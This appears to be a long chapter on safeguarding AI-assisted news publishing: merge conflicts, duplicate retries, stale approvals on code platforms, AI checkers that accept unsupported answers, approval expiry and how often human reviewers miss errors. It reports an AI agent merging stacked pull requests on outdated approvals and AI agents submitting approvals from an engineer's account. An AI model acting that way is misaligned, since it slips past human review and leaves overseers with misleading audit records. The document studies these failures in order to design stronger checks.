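Automatic merging saves the most time. *CoWriter* (2026) describes a writing tool in which a person and an AI edit the same document while software called Yjs merges their changes in real time. This works well while the person is watching the text, because they can see when a merged sentence makes no sense.

Automatic merging is riskier when nobody is watching. XWiki's *Merge on save* explains that if two people edit very different parts of a page, the user "won't notice" that the software has merged their work. This is convenient for an office wiki, as intended.

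Suppose the trial article gives the number of patients in both the summary and paragraph four. The reporter finds this repetitive and deletes the number from paragraph four, since it is in the summary. At the same time, the AI author deletes it from the summary, since it is in paragraph four. The two edits touch different lines, so the software merges them without flagging a conflict. Both edits were reasonable, but together they removed the fact that the trial had only 40 patients, and neither author has seen the merged article.

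Lyu and colleagues make the same criticism of line-by-line code merging, which catches clashes in the wording but can produce a program that doesn't run. A missing caveat in an article is harder to notice than a broken program, because the article still reads well, while the program usually gives an error message.

Lyu and colleagues' own system asks an AI agent whether another agent's change affects its work, and has it repair only the affected parts. The agents finished 1.4 times as fast as when they took turns, but a cheap model misjudged whether a change mattered in 5% of trials. That error rate is acceptable for early drafts that a person will read later, but not for a text about to be published.

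A publisher can allow merging during drafting as long as the merged version counts as a new revision, with its own checks and human review. Once review has begun, the system should return a stale submission to its author and show the differences, even if the software could merge it.

### Retries that publish the same article twice

Simultaneous work can also produce two copies of one article. Suppose the publishing job sends the trial article to the website, the site publishes it, and the reply gets lost. The job has no confirmation that it succeeded, so it sends the article again. Lyu and colleagues distinguish requests that replace something, which a program can safely repeat, from requests that create something, which leave two entries if sent twice.

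One solution is to choose the article's address before publishing it, then have the job tell the server to create the page only if nothing is there yet. The HTTP standard provides the condition "If-None-Match: *" for this, and *412 precondition failed* shows how to use it. If the job repeats the request, the server returns error 412, and the job can check that the page already holds the approved article.

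For other actions, the job can give each one a unique key and have the database reject any key it has already stored. The key has to be the same on every retry, so generating a new random key for each attempt gives no protection. Pang and colleagues build their keys from the piece of work, the phase and the exact version. For the trial article, the key might combine the article's number, the word "website" and the hash of revision 7, so a later correction gets a new key and can update the same page. An email alert's key should probably leave out the hash, or subscribers will get another alert after every minor correction.

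Pang and colleagues' agents also look for an existing result before writing anything. This helps after a crash, but two copies of a job can still both look, find nothing and publish. A database that refuses duplicate keys does the check and the write in one step.

The hardest case is an action outside the publisher's own system. A job might hand an alert for 50,000 subscribers to an email company and crash before recording the handoff. Its reservation then expires and another job takes over. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that expiry doesn't undo an action already under way, and that a new reservation number doesn't show that the earlier action failed. The new job should resend the request with the same key if the email company accepts one, or ask the company whether the alert went out. If neither is possible, a person has to decide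 whether to risk sending the alert twice or not at all. It is better to risk sending nothing for an ordinary story, but to risk a duplicate for a correction to a medical figure.

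## When an approval no longer applies

A publication check can pass an article that the publisher should no longer run. Suppose the health editor approves revision 7 of the trial article on Friday for release on Monday, and on Sunday the journal retracts the trial paper. Revision 7 hasn't changed, so its hash still matches the approval record. The editor had the right to approve it, nobody has used the approval, and it doesn't expire until Monday night. The job therefore publishes the article despite the retraction.

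By Monday the editor's decision had become a **stale approval**, one made before the text, sources, rules or circumstances changed. Pang and colleagues' condition fresh(r, G) rules out such approvals, but software can apply the condition only if it can detect what changed.

### What can change after approval

| What changes | How software can detect it | What a content hash alone misses |
|---|---|---|
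| The text | Compare the package's hash with the approval record | Edits to parts of the page that the manifest excludes |
| The sources | Fetch them again, compare hashes, and look up retractions | A correction or retraction |
| The request or the rules | Compare hashes of the commission and the rulebook | A new audience or a new editorial rule |
| The surroundings | Compare versions of related items that someone has listed | News events and other articles on the subject |
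| The time | Compare the expiry time with the server's clock | Phrases such as "next week" going out of date |

Detecting a change in a source takes more work than detecting a change in the text. The publisher's stored copy of the trial report never changes, so a program has to fetch the report again before publication and compare the two. It should hash only the report's text, because a hash of the whole web page would change with every advertisement. A journal may also post a retraction on a separate page without changing the report, so the program needs to look up the study in a database of retractions. If someone interviewed by phone withdraws a remark, the withdrawal has to be entered by hand.

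To decide when an approval no longer applies, a publisher can copy the rules of Auto-Lorebook, a tool that turns transcripts into a wiki. Its documentation page *Artifact staleness* lists the inputs the tool records for each generated file, including the transcript, a list of corrections, the model's name and a hash of the model's settings. A newsroom could record each article's commission and the editorial rules in the same way. Suppose the newsroom starts to require absolute risks beside relative ones, because a 12% cut in relapses may mean only that 44 patients in 100 relapsed instead of 50. The rulebook's hash would change, and the system could list every article approved before the new rule.

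Changes outside the article are the hardest to monitor. After an article about a treatment is approved, a regulator might suspend the treatment, or the same website might report a second trial with the opposite result. Software can check for other articles with the same trial registration number, but nobody can list every event that might matter, so the publisher also depends on people who follow the news and can quickly cancel an approval.

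A text can become wrong just because time passes. In *Who Approved This?*, an account of AI coding agents at the London startup Bashi AI, Manji (2026) mentions a software test whose result depended on the date, so the same code could pass one day and fail another. An article that promises results "next week" has the same problem.

### How code-hosting platforms cancel approvals

Programmers have dealt with stale approvals for years, because teams often approve a code change some time before they merge it. On GitHub, a developer works on a separate version of the code, called a branch, and opens a pull request to merge it into the main version. When a reviewer approves, GitHub records the difference between the branch and the main version. If that difference later changes and the team has turned on the relevant setting, GitHub dismisses the approval and blocks the merge until someone approves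 again.

New work on the branch changes the difference, and other people's work on the main version can too. GitHub measures the difference from the **merge base**, the last version shared by the branch and the main version. Suppose a reviewer approves a change that relies on a table, and a colleague then corrects that table in the main version. When the author brings the branch up to date, the merge base moves forward to include the correction, but the reviewer has not seen the change alongside the corrected table.

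In 2023 GitHub began dismissing approvals when the merge base changes after a review, though it said that most would survive if the move introduced nothing new. It also closed two gaps:

- A developer could create the merge on their own computer, add unreviewed changes and upload the result. GitHub now rejects such an upload unless it exactly matches the merge that GitHub itself would generate.
- GitHub used to combine approvals from separate pull requests that pointed to the same code. An approval now counts only for the request that the reviewer approved.

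Approvals can still be dismissed more often than the content actually changes. Bazarova's *Why are my reviews being dismissed in my pipeline* describes teams that approve several pull requests, merge one, and find that the others have lost their approvals even though their contents are the same.

Manji counted 106 approvals that GitHub dismissed at Bashi AI between 28 September and 16 October 2026. The dismissals affected 84 of the 332 pull requests that people or their coding agents had opened.

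| What happened after the approval | Approvals dismissed |
|---|---|
| Someone rewrote the branch's history, with or without changing its content | 51 |
| Someone merged the main version into the branch | 29 |
| Someone added new work | 26 |

Reviewers approved 83 of the 84 again before the merge. The exception was a production release, which got its new approval five hours late. One engineer told Manji that approving an unchanged diff again took "close to zero effort". That suggests strict dismissal added little work, but it's impossible to tell from Manji's records how many of the second approvals involved a person. In this period, AI agents submitted every approval that the technical lead's account gave to a colleague's pull request.

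#### Keeping an approval when the difference is the same

Several tools are designed to avoid pointless second reviews. Graphite's *dismiss-stale-approvals* (2024) compares the old and new versions of a change and dismisses approvals only if the change itself differs. Bitbucket, another code-hosting service, has a similar option, according to Atlassian's *We are introducing a new premium merge condition in the repository settings*. GitLab's *Merge request approval settings* describes a fingerprint of the change, called a patch-id, that often allows an approval to remain valid when a developer moves a branch onto newer code.

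A fingerprint of the difference is less predictable than a hash of the whole text. In GitLab's *Do not reset merge request approvals when doing a rebase*, a customer reports that merging the main version into a branch only sometimes reset the approvals. According to the reply, a merge can move the changed lines enough to alter the fingerprint.

Gerrit, another code-review tool, classifies each new version by the kind of change, and the team chooses which kinds keep an approval, according to its documentation, *Review Labels*. By default, a person's approval stays valid when a change is moved onto newer code if the edited lines and the lines around them are the same. The label for passing automated tests doesn't, because tests run on the combined program and the newer code could break it.

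An editor's approval of an article is closer to the test result than to a code reviewer's approval, because it covers the whole page and not just a change. A new sentence in paragraph two can alter the meaning of an untouched paragraph four. An unchanged hash of the whole package is therefore a better basis for keeping the approval than an unchanged edit.

Gerrit can also keep approvals when a new version touches the same list of files, even if their contents have changed. A publisher shouldn't copy that option, because an approval would then survive a change from 12% to 21% in the text. Gerrit's treatment of rejections is worth copying, though. The strongest negative vote blocks every later version until the reviewer changes it, while the strongest positive vote has to apply to the latest version. An editor's objection to a medical claim should likewise stand through later edits until the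 editor withdraws it.

For work with several reviewers, GitLab offers a narrower reset that removes only the approvals of people responsible for the files that changed. A statistician who approved the trial's chart would then see the article again only if the chart changed, provided the system treats the chart's data and caption as part of it.

#### Approvals sent from an old page

A reviewer can also approve a text without knowing that it has changed. Suppose the editor opens revision 7 at 10:00, the copy-editing program saves revision 8 at 10:01, and the editor clicks "approve" at 10:02 on a page that still shows revision 7. If the server attaches the approval to the latest revision, the record will contain revision 8's hash. The publication check will then find a match and publish revision 8, with the 21% figure, even though the editor read revision 7.

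Atlassian's *Comment/Approve vs Push race* reports a bug in an early version of Bitbucket in which an approval went to newly pushed code without the reviewer noticing.

The fix is for the review page to send the hash of the version it displayed along with the approval. According to GitLab's *Merge request approvals API*, GitLab rejects an approval with error 409 if the hash sent with it doesn't match the current version. The hash is optional, and an approval sent without one applies to whatever version is current. GitLab also rejects an approval if someone has changed the merge request's target branch, since that can change the diff without changing the hash.

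Mergify's *Dismiss Reviews* describes an action that runs after a new upload and dismisses earlier approvals, as well as any that arrive later for a version the upload replaced. Mergify's own updates don't trigger it. A publisher that gave its copy-editing program the same exemption would be back to publishing 21%.

#### Why dismissal isn't enough by itself

Dismissing an approval takes time, and a fast program can act before the approval is gone. In GitLab's *Race condition in remove_approvals_with_new_commit allows merge before approvals are removed*, a user describes a script that uploaded a change and immediately asked GitLab to merge it. The request usually failed but occasionally succeeded, apparently because GitLab removed the old approvals in a background process. The feature worked correctly at human speed. The publishing job should therefore compare the hashes itself, even if another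 program is supposed to cancel stale approvals.

GitHub dismisses outdated approvals only on branches that the rule covers. On 14 October an AI agent at Bashi AI merged seven stacked pull requests in 58 seconds into working branches that the rule didn't cover. Each merge changed the next request in the stack, so six of the seven were merged on approvals of outdated versions. When the combined change reached the protected main branch, GitHub dismissed the old approval and an engineer had to approve the new version. The six outdated approvals remain in the records, and would mislead an auditor who only counted approvals.

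### The case against strict dismissal

The Open Source Security Foundation recommends dismissing approvals after any new code change. Its *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns that faulty code could get in after approval, or that an attacker could add dangerous code just before a merge. But it rates the lack of this rule as low severity.

The *Differential User Guide* for Phabricator, an older code-review tool, defends keeping an approval after the author edits the approved change. Reviewers often accept a change while pointing out a couple of typos, and authors have a reason to leave the typos if fixing them means waiting for another review. Phabricator therefore keeps the approval but lets authors request another review after a big change. If people abuse this, the guide suggests telling them to stop.

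Haack (2026), in *On Stale PR Reviews*, raises a different objection, that having to review again after every small change teaches people to skim. Strict dismissal would therefore make them more likely to miss the change that matters. Haack offers no data, but one of Manji's engineers also said that re-approving unchanged diffs added little.

Phabricator's approach depends on authors who can tell a minor change from a major one. A copy-editing program can't do that reliably, and social pressure won't improve its behavior. Haack's objection is stronger, because an editor who gets ten requests with nothing new to read will probably approve the eleventh without looking. But the objection applies mostly to requests like those. A publisher should ask again only when the package or something else in the approval record has changed, and should show the editor only that change so there is little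 to skim.

#### Refusing, warning or only logging

Auto-Lorebook varies its response by stage.

| Stage | Response when a recorded input has changed |
|---|---|
| A plan or draft that nobody has approved | Refuses to continue, and names the change and the command that fixes it |
| An approved reading of a transcript | Warns, but keeps the approval |
| An approved fact in the wiki | Gives no warning, but keeps the old hashes so that people can search them |

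Its developers regard approval of a reading as a human commitment that a change to a settings file shouldn't silently cancel. They also had a version of the problem Bazarova describes. Approving a new entry changes the wiki's index, so under a strict rule each approval would invalidate every other draft awaiting review. The tool therefore compares a draft with the index as it stood when that stage of work began.

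A news publisher needs a different order because its risk is greatest at publication. During drafting, a warning about a changed source is enough, since someone will review the article later. If a source changes between final approval and publication, the system should refuse to publish. If a journal retracts the trial after publication, the system should alert an editor rather than just log the retraction, because readers can still see the claim.

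Auto-Lorebook's hashes also miss some changes and flag others that don't matter. If someone edits an intermediate file by hand, its list of inputs stays the same, so the next stage doesn't detect the change. And because the tool hashes raw bytes, an extra space can trigger regeneration. Its developers accept this because regenerating a file takes little effort, but rereading a 60-page report would take an editor much more.

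### What to publish when the text has changed

Once the system detects a change, it has to publish the new text, the old text, or nothing. Alpay and Alpay compared these choices in a September 2026 study. A language model gave the approvals in that study, so the error rates don't apply to human editors.

Alpay and Alpay first measured how good the approvals were. They took 900 AI-written answers to 150 tasks from RAGTruth, a collection in which people have marked the passages that the supplied sources don't support. Of these, 302 contained at least one such passage. The checker came from Lightcap, a working application, and judged several things at once, including whether an answer did what the request asked and whether the sources supported it. They then gave the same model a simpler prompt, which asked only whether the evidence supported every factual claim.

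| Checker | Unsupported answers accepted (of 302) | Share of supported answers accepted | Unsupported share of all accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcap's checker, largest model | 291 | 95.2% | 33.8% |
| Simpler prompt, same model | 41 | 66.9% | 9.3% |
| Accepting everything | 302 | 100% | 33.6% |

The answers that Lightcap's checker accepted were no more reliable than the full set. The simpler prompt stopped far more unsupported answers, but it also rejected about a third of the good ones, roughly 200 answers that a person would have to restore. The prompts differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered. A larger model helped very little, since the two smaller versions of Lightcap's checker accepted 301 and 297 of the 302.

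#### Five policies for a revised answer

In the second experiment, a larger model changed 28 of a small model's 65 approved answers. Alpay and Alpay applied five policies to all 65 and counted an answer as wrong if it didn't match a human reference answer.

| Policy | Answers published | Wrong | Error rate | Correct answers published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the revision under the old approval | 65 | 24 | 36.9% | 41 |
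| Block any changed answer | 37 | 2 | 5.4% | 35 |
| Restore the approved answer | 65 | 12 | 18.5% | 53 |
| Recheck the revision, and publish nothing if it fails | 53 | 14 | 26.4% | 39 |
| Recheck the revision, and restore the approved answer if it fails | 65 | 18 | 27.7% | 47 |

Blocking had by far the lowest error rate, but it withheld 28 answers, 18 of which had a correct approved version. Restoring the approved answer published the largest number of correct answers.

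Blocking had a low error rate because the larger model was fairly good at picking out doubtful answers, even though its replacements matched the references less often. Two of the 37 answers it left alone were wrong, while the original was wrong in 10 of the 28 it changed. A late change to an article may similarly be a reason to look at that passage again, whether or not the change is an improvement.

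Rechecking did worse than restoring because the checker approved 16 of the 28 revisions, and 12 of those 16 were wrong. If P is the number of correct answers that the policy replaced with wrong ones, C is the number of wrong answers that it corrected, and N is the number of cases, the change in the error rate compared with restoring is

(P − C) / N = (9 − 3) / 65 ≈ 9.2 percentage points

This formula holds for any checker. Rechecking pays only if the revisions that pass correct more errors than they introduce.

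The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the 9.2-point difference runs from −1.7 to 19.6, so rechecking could even be slightly better than restoring. The scoring also exaggerates the damage. For example, one revision was counted as an error because it expanded a year into a full date, although the source supported that date. Other revisions were real mistakes. One omitted a country when the question asked for two, and in a later round a model replaced the sculptor Bernini with Canova. The checker approved all three revisions. With partial credit for overlapping words, restoring scored 90.3% and rechecking with restoration scored 86.0%.

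More rounds of revision did not steadily lower the error rate. Over two further revisions by different models, the rate for rechecking with restoration fell from 27.7% to 23.1%, then rose back to 27.7%.

Alpay and Alpay also ran a much larger replay with the RAGTruth answers, replacing each approved answer with every other answer to the same task. With the largest checker this gave 4,298 cases, and rechecking with restoration did exactly as well as restoring alone, with 785 harmful replacements and 785 helpful ones. They tied because the replay includes every pair of answers in both directions, so each harmful swap has a helpful reverse. Real revisions go in only one direction, so the replay can't show whether rechecking them helps.

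The results support restoring the approved revision when an automatic program made the late change and the publisher has only a weak way to check it. A reporter's correction still needs an editor's decision before anything is published.

### When only the sources change

None of the five policies would have stopped the article about the retracted trial, because its text didn't change. Alpay and Alpay tested this situation on the same 65 approvals by changing one thing at a time.

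| What they changed | Cases | Publication check accepted | Restore function accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| The answer's text | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| The request | 65 | 0 | 0 |
| The requirements for an answer | 65 | 0 | 0 |
| The source fingerprint | 65 | **65** | 0 |

A source fingerprint is a short identifier for the evidence behind an answer. Lightcap compared fingerprints when restoring an old answer but not when publishing one, so its publication check accepted every case in which only the evidence had changed. Alpay and Alpay tested this by altering fingerprints rather than by observing real retractions, so the result shows how the code behaves but not how often the problem arises.

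They also proved that no cleverer rule could fix this without more information. Let b be the text, r the request, c the requirements and e the sources. The publication check receives only

φ(b, r, c, e) = (H(b), r, c)

where H(b) is the text's hash. Now take two situations that differ only in e. In one the trial stands and the article should appear, and in the other the journal has retracted it and the article should not. The check receives exactly the same input both times. A rule that always gives the same output for the same input must publish in both situations or refuse in both, so it is wrong in one of them.

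Random choice doesn't help either. A rule that publishes with probability p does so in both situations, so it wrongly refuses the sound article with probability 1 − p and wrongly publishes the retracted one with probability p. These probabilities add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other.

The remedy is to put the source fingerprint in the approval record and compare it again at publication. When Alpay and Alpay added this comparison, the check rejected all 65 cases with changed sources and accepted all 65 unchanged ones. A missing fingerprint has to count as a failure, because a program may otherwise skip the comparison, as Lightcap's restore function did when the evidence identifier was empty.

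The fingerprint also has to reflect the source's current state. Hashing the newsroom's stored copy of the trial report will give the same value on Monday as on Friday. To detect the retraction, the fingerprint has to cover both the report as it now appears online and its entry in a retraction database.

The same proof applies to changes in rules and surroundings, and to the passage of time. If a change can invalidate an approval and the publication check receives no information about it, the check will sometimes be wrong. A changed fingerprint doesn't prove that the article is wrong, since the journal may only have corrected an author's address. The system should show the editor what changed and ask for a new decision.

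### How long an approval should last

Nobody can fingerprint everything, so approvals also need an expiry time that the server enforces. Bernstein's *Approval cards v2* describes a tool that does this for human approvals of AI agents' actions. If someone clicks "approve" too late, the server refuses and logs the attempt, even if the button is still on the screen.

Bernstein's deadline limits how long the person has to decide, but a publisher's expiry time has to limit how long the publishing job can use that decision.

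A single time limit on approvals for all articles will be too long for election results and too short for a feature about Roman roads. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) propose calculating the limit for each approval. They study software that adjusts a running system, such as the radio settings of a sensor network, after a language model has approved the adjustment. The system keeps changing while the model works, so a correct approval can become wrong before the software acts on it.

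Their method estimates how long the system will stay on the safe side of a threshold. It divides the current safety margin, m, by a running average of recent movement, v:

validity time = m / v

After each step, the program updates the average:

new v = 0.1 × (latest change) + 0.9 × (old v)

A minimum value for v stops a motionless system from getting an unlimited approval, and a maximum caps the result.

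Suppose an AI-written election story says that Smith is ahead. Smith leads by 4,000 votes, and the lead has recently changed by an average of about 500 votes a minute, so the approval is good for 4,000 / 500 = 8 minutes. In the next minute the lead drops by 1,500, to 2,500. The average, which gives the latest minute a weight of 0.1, rises to 0.1 × 1,500 + 0.9 × 500 = 600, so the approval is now good for only 2,500 / 600, or about four minutes. This time is measured from when the program read the vote count, not from when the editor clicked "approve", because the count was already going out of date while the editor read the story.

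Shraga and colleagues tested the method in five simulated systems. Without it, between 3.4% and 24.7% of initially correct approvals were wrong eight steps later, compared with 0% to 1.8% with it. A reference program gave the approvals, so these figures measure only expiry, not mistakes by a language model.

A method that expires approvals too early would also get low figures, so its effect on performance matters too. In the sensor network, the system scored −960 both with the method and with no expiry, while a fixed deadline lowered the score to −1,200. This result favours calculated limits, but Shraga and colleagues examined the trade-off in only one of the five systems.

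An approval's age alone was a poor guide to whether it still applied. After eight steps, the correct verdict had changed in 5.3% of cases in one system and 48.4% in another. In two systems, it had already changed in about 48% of cases after a single step, so even a very short fixed time limit would have let many stale approvals through.

The method needs a meaningful number for the safety margin, a usable estimate of how fast that margin changes, a reliable measure of the approval's age, and a safe fallback. Vote counts and share prices can meet these conditions. Even then, the result is only an estimate, since one large batch of votes could put Smith behind at once.

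Most articles don't meet these conditions. A study doesn't move towards retraction at a measurable rate. If a program treated the trial report as a number that hadn't changed for a year, it would grant the longest possible approval even on the day before the journal retracted the report. Checking the sources again at publication protects the trial article much better, and a fixed time limit on the approval, chosen by subject, covers changes that nobody thought to monitor.

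The fallback for an expired approval should depend on how much harm a delay would do. Delaying the trial article by an hour does no harm, but holding back a flood warning could be worse than publishing a slightly old water level. For live figures, the writer can often avoid the problem by stating the time. For example, "Smith led by 4,000 votes at 9:40 pm" will still be true the next morning, while "Smith is ahead" may be false in eight minutes.

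## What a reviewer can check, and how long it takes

Even when the published text is exactly the one the editor approved, it can contain an error the editor missed. Any careful reader can spot some errors in the trial article, but to find others, the editor needs a source, specialist knowledge, or information that isn't in the package.

| Kind of check | Examples in the trial article | What the reviewer needs |
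|---|---|---|
| Visible on the page | The headline says 21% and the body 12%; the tone is too excited | The text |
| Checkable against a source | A quotation, a figure, a citation | The source, and time to find the right passage |
| Needs expertise | Whether 40 patients are enough to support the conclusion | Knowledge of how trials work |
| Close to uncheckable in a review | A side effect the article leaves out; an analysis the investigators ran but never recorded; a contrary trial the AI ignored | Information from outside the package |

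Looking for contradictions is quick, and software can do part of it by comparing the figures in the headline and the body. But a reviewer can't rely much on good writing to decide which drafts need a closer look. Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, had experts edit research abstracts, some written by people and some by AI, and then had other experts vote to accept or reject them. Whether a person or an AI had written an abstract made no difference to the votes.

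Reviewers can often check a citation with one search, but many don't. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) documents 100 AI-invented citations in papers that NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, had accepted. Two of the citations gave an author's name as "Firstname Lastname", though three to five experts had reviewed each paper. In a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 reviewers said they didn't check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one. Peer review stops some papers with fake citations, according to *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of conferences on language technology. Software can check that a cited work exists, which leaves people more time to check whether it supports the claim.

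An editor can confirm every sentence against its source and still miss a bad argument. *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 390 AI-generated research papers with human-written papers on the same problems. Each part of an AI-generated paper could look plausible while the reasoning connecting them failed. Finding this kind of fault takes someone who knows the field. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) reported a randomised trial of one remedy, in which adding a statistician to the usual medical reviewers improved the manuscripts.

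Omissions are the hardest errors to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions. In one paper, for example, Litvak deleted the statements about whether the researchers had registered their plan in advance and whether they had reported every measure. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the one that worked.

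Human reviewers also have difficulty noticing omissions. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* cites a study in which peer reviewers of medical trials missed more omissions than they detected. A specialist who expects a trial report to list side effects may notice that the list is missing. But if an AI retrieved five studies and left out the two that disagreed, a reviewer can't find that out without a record of the system's searches.

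### How long checking takes

Newsrooms know more about how much time AI saves than about how long checking takes. In a survey of 448 newsrooms described in Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, efficiency was the most common measure of success with AI. When Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, asked three Norwegian news organisations how long their human checks took, none had measured it.

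Trattner directs a media research centre at the University of Bergen and discloses funding for the centre from Schibsted Media and the daily Bergens Tidende, as well as a grant application in preparation with Fjell-Ljom, a small local paper.

Schibsted owns VG, Norway's largest newspaper, where an AI model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of about 200 new articles a day. A second model checks the suggestions, then a journalist does, and in some newsrooms an editor does too. In October 2026 the second model rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system. This saves people from reading many poor suggestions, but the rejection rate doesn't show how many poor ones the second model let through.

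Bergens Tidende publishes 15 to 20 of its own stories a day. AI writes a short version of each finished story, but the paper doesn't currently let it write the stories themselves. Jan Stian Vold, the paper's development editor, gave Trattner these estimates.

| Task | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| The reporter writes the short version by hand | 3 to 5 minutes |
| The reporter checks an AI-written short version | A few seconds to 2 minutes |
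| An editor checks it as well | 1 to 2 minutes |

Checking is clearly quicker than writing for the reporter. The reporter's and editor's checks together can take four minutes, about as long as writing the text by hand, so the total time saved depends on whether an editor would also have read a handwritten version. Vold guesses that one AI version in ten needs a fix, usually for clumsy grammar or a missed main point, and says the model "almost never" invents anything.

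Trattner says the check takes little time because the reporter already knows the story. Someone who didn't do the work must first find out what the right answer is. Trattner contrasts the newsroom with a survey of 1,150 American employees, who reported spending nearly two hours dealing with each piece of AI-generated work that only looked finished. Those were self-reports about longer documents, so the survey figure isn't directly comparable with the newsroom's.

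In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues asked 22 people who hadn't worked on an article to check its statistical claims, with the underlying data, a chart builder and AI help beside the text. On average, participants reached six verdicts in 24.3 minutes, or about four minutes a claim. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a large study in which doctors could spend longer editing AI-drafted replies than writing their own, because the drafts contained errors and unnecessary details.

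The Norwegian estimates therefore don't apply to an article that an AI has researched and drafted on its own. No reporter did the work, so nobody can check the article quickly. If a publisher plans its staffing around "two minutes per article", its reviewers will probably spend that long on articles that need an hour.

The reporter's check also won't catch errors that were already in the reporter's story. If the reporter misread the trial report and wrote 21% instead of 12%, the AI's summary will also give 21%, and the reporter will find nothing wrong because the summary matches the story. Someone else has to check the story against the trial report.

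### What people catch when researchers plant errors

Researchers measure how many errors reviewers miss by planting known ones and counting how many the reviewers report. *The Peer Review Process* describes an early experiment from 1998, in which Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper that the medical journal BMJ was about to publish. They sent it to 420 reviewers, and the 221 who replied found two errors on average. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Hiding the authors' names or making reviewers sign their reports didn't help.

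*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analysed a larger trial with 607 BMJ reviewers. Over several months, each reviewer received the same three papers, each with nine major errors in its methods. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They took their time, averaging 109 minutes per review if untrained and 117 if trained, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*.

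Those averages understate how well the reviewers did. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), the original report of the trial, notes that some reviewers may have stopped looking for errors once they had found enough to reject the paper. Even in the untrained group, 76% correctly recommended rejecting the second paper, and an editor who followed that advice would have published none of its nine errors.

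A recommendation to publish was weaker evidence than a rejection, because reviewers who didn't reject a paper had, on average, noticed fewer errors. The most commonly detected error was biased randomisation, an unfair way of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had found it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't.

The trial also tested a one-day workshop and a self-teaching package. Trained reviewers found about three major errors in the next paper, while untrained reviewers found 2.13, but six months later there was no longer evidence of a benefit. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, concluded from ten studies that training may slightly improve error detection.

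#### Doctors checking AI drafts

In a 2025 experiment reported in PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors each received 18 messages from fictitious patients, with an AI-drafted reply to each. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the doctors could edit any draft before "sending" it.

Each faulty draft got past 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) adds that the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 75% of the doctors considered the AI's drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that 19 of the 20 doctors sent at least one message with an error. The experiment was small, and the doctors may have been less careful because no real patient was waiting for an answer, but they also didn't have a full clinic to get through.

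#### What the reviewer sees beside the text

People can detect errors much better when the task is narrower. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 members of the public AI-generated answers to questions about three science articles, such as where a study took place or what it found (*To Believe or Not To Believe*). On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. Participants judged each answer with one of three aids: the full article, the three most relevant paragraphs, or an AI-written explanation of the answer.

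| Aid | Average time per answer | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 41% | 2% |

The times are averages for correct judgements only. The last two columns follow from the published averages for accuracy (the share of answers people judged correctly) and acceptance (the share they accepted). Both include the right answers that people accepted. Accuracy also includes the wrong answers they caught, while acceptance includes the wrong ones they missed. Subtracting one from the other removes the right answers, so if exactly 30% of answers are wrong,

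share of wrong answers caught = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6

For the full article, this gives (0.857 − 0.715 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 74%.

The problem with the AI explanations didn't show in the overall accuracy scores, which were 85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8%, with no statistically significant differences. People who read the explanations scored well because they accepted nearly everything and most answers were right. They missed more than half of the errors, an example of automation bias. An organisation that measures its reviewers only by overall accuracy could easily miss the same problem, especially if its AI is right far more than 70% of the time.

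Checking may also have been easier in the experiment than it usually is. Participants judged one short answer at a time, and the source was a short article for general readers. An editor reviewing a full report first has to pick out the claims that need checking.

### Checking only some of the claims

Editors rarely have time to check every claim in a long report, so they check a few. Suppose a report contains 120 claims, three of them false, and the editor checks 20 at random. That leaves 100 unchecked. The chance that the first false claim is among those 100 is 100/120. If it is, the chance for the second is 99/119, and then 98/118 for the third. The chance of missing all three is therefore

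(100 × 99 × 98) / (120 × 119 × 118) ≈ 58%

The table gives the result for other sample sizes. The times are based on 46 seconds a claim, from the full-article group in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, and four minutes a claim, from Nguyen-Truong and colleagues.

| Claims checked | Chance of missing all three | Chance of checking all three | Time at 46 seconds each | Time at 4 minutes each |
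|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58% | 0.4% | 15 minutes | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 40 | 29% | 4% | 31 minutes | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 60 | 12% | 12% | 46 minutes | 4 hours |
| 100 | 0.4% | 58% | 1 hour 17 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 120 | 0% | 100% | 1 hour 32 minutes | 8 hours |

Sampling is a decent way to detect an unreliable report but a poor way to correct one. If 3 of a report's 120 claims are false, an editor who checks 60 at random has an 88% chance of checking at least one false claim. The sample is useful if the editor then sends the whole report back. If the editor instead corrects only the errors in the sample and approves the rest, an average of 1.5 false claims will remain.

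These figures also assume that the editor recognises every false claim they check. An editor who recognises only 74% of them, as in the full-article group, has a 41% chance of catching all three false ones even after checking all 120 claims (0.74 × 0.74 × 0.74), assuming each miss is independent of the others.

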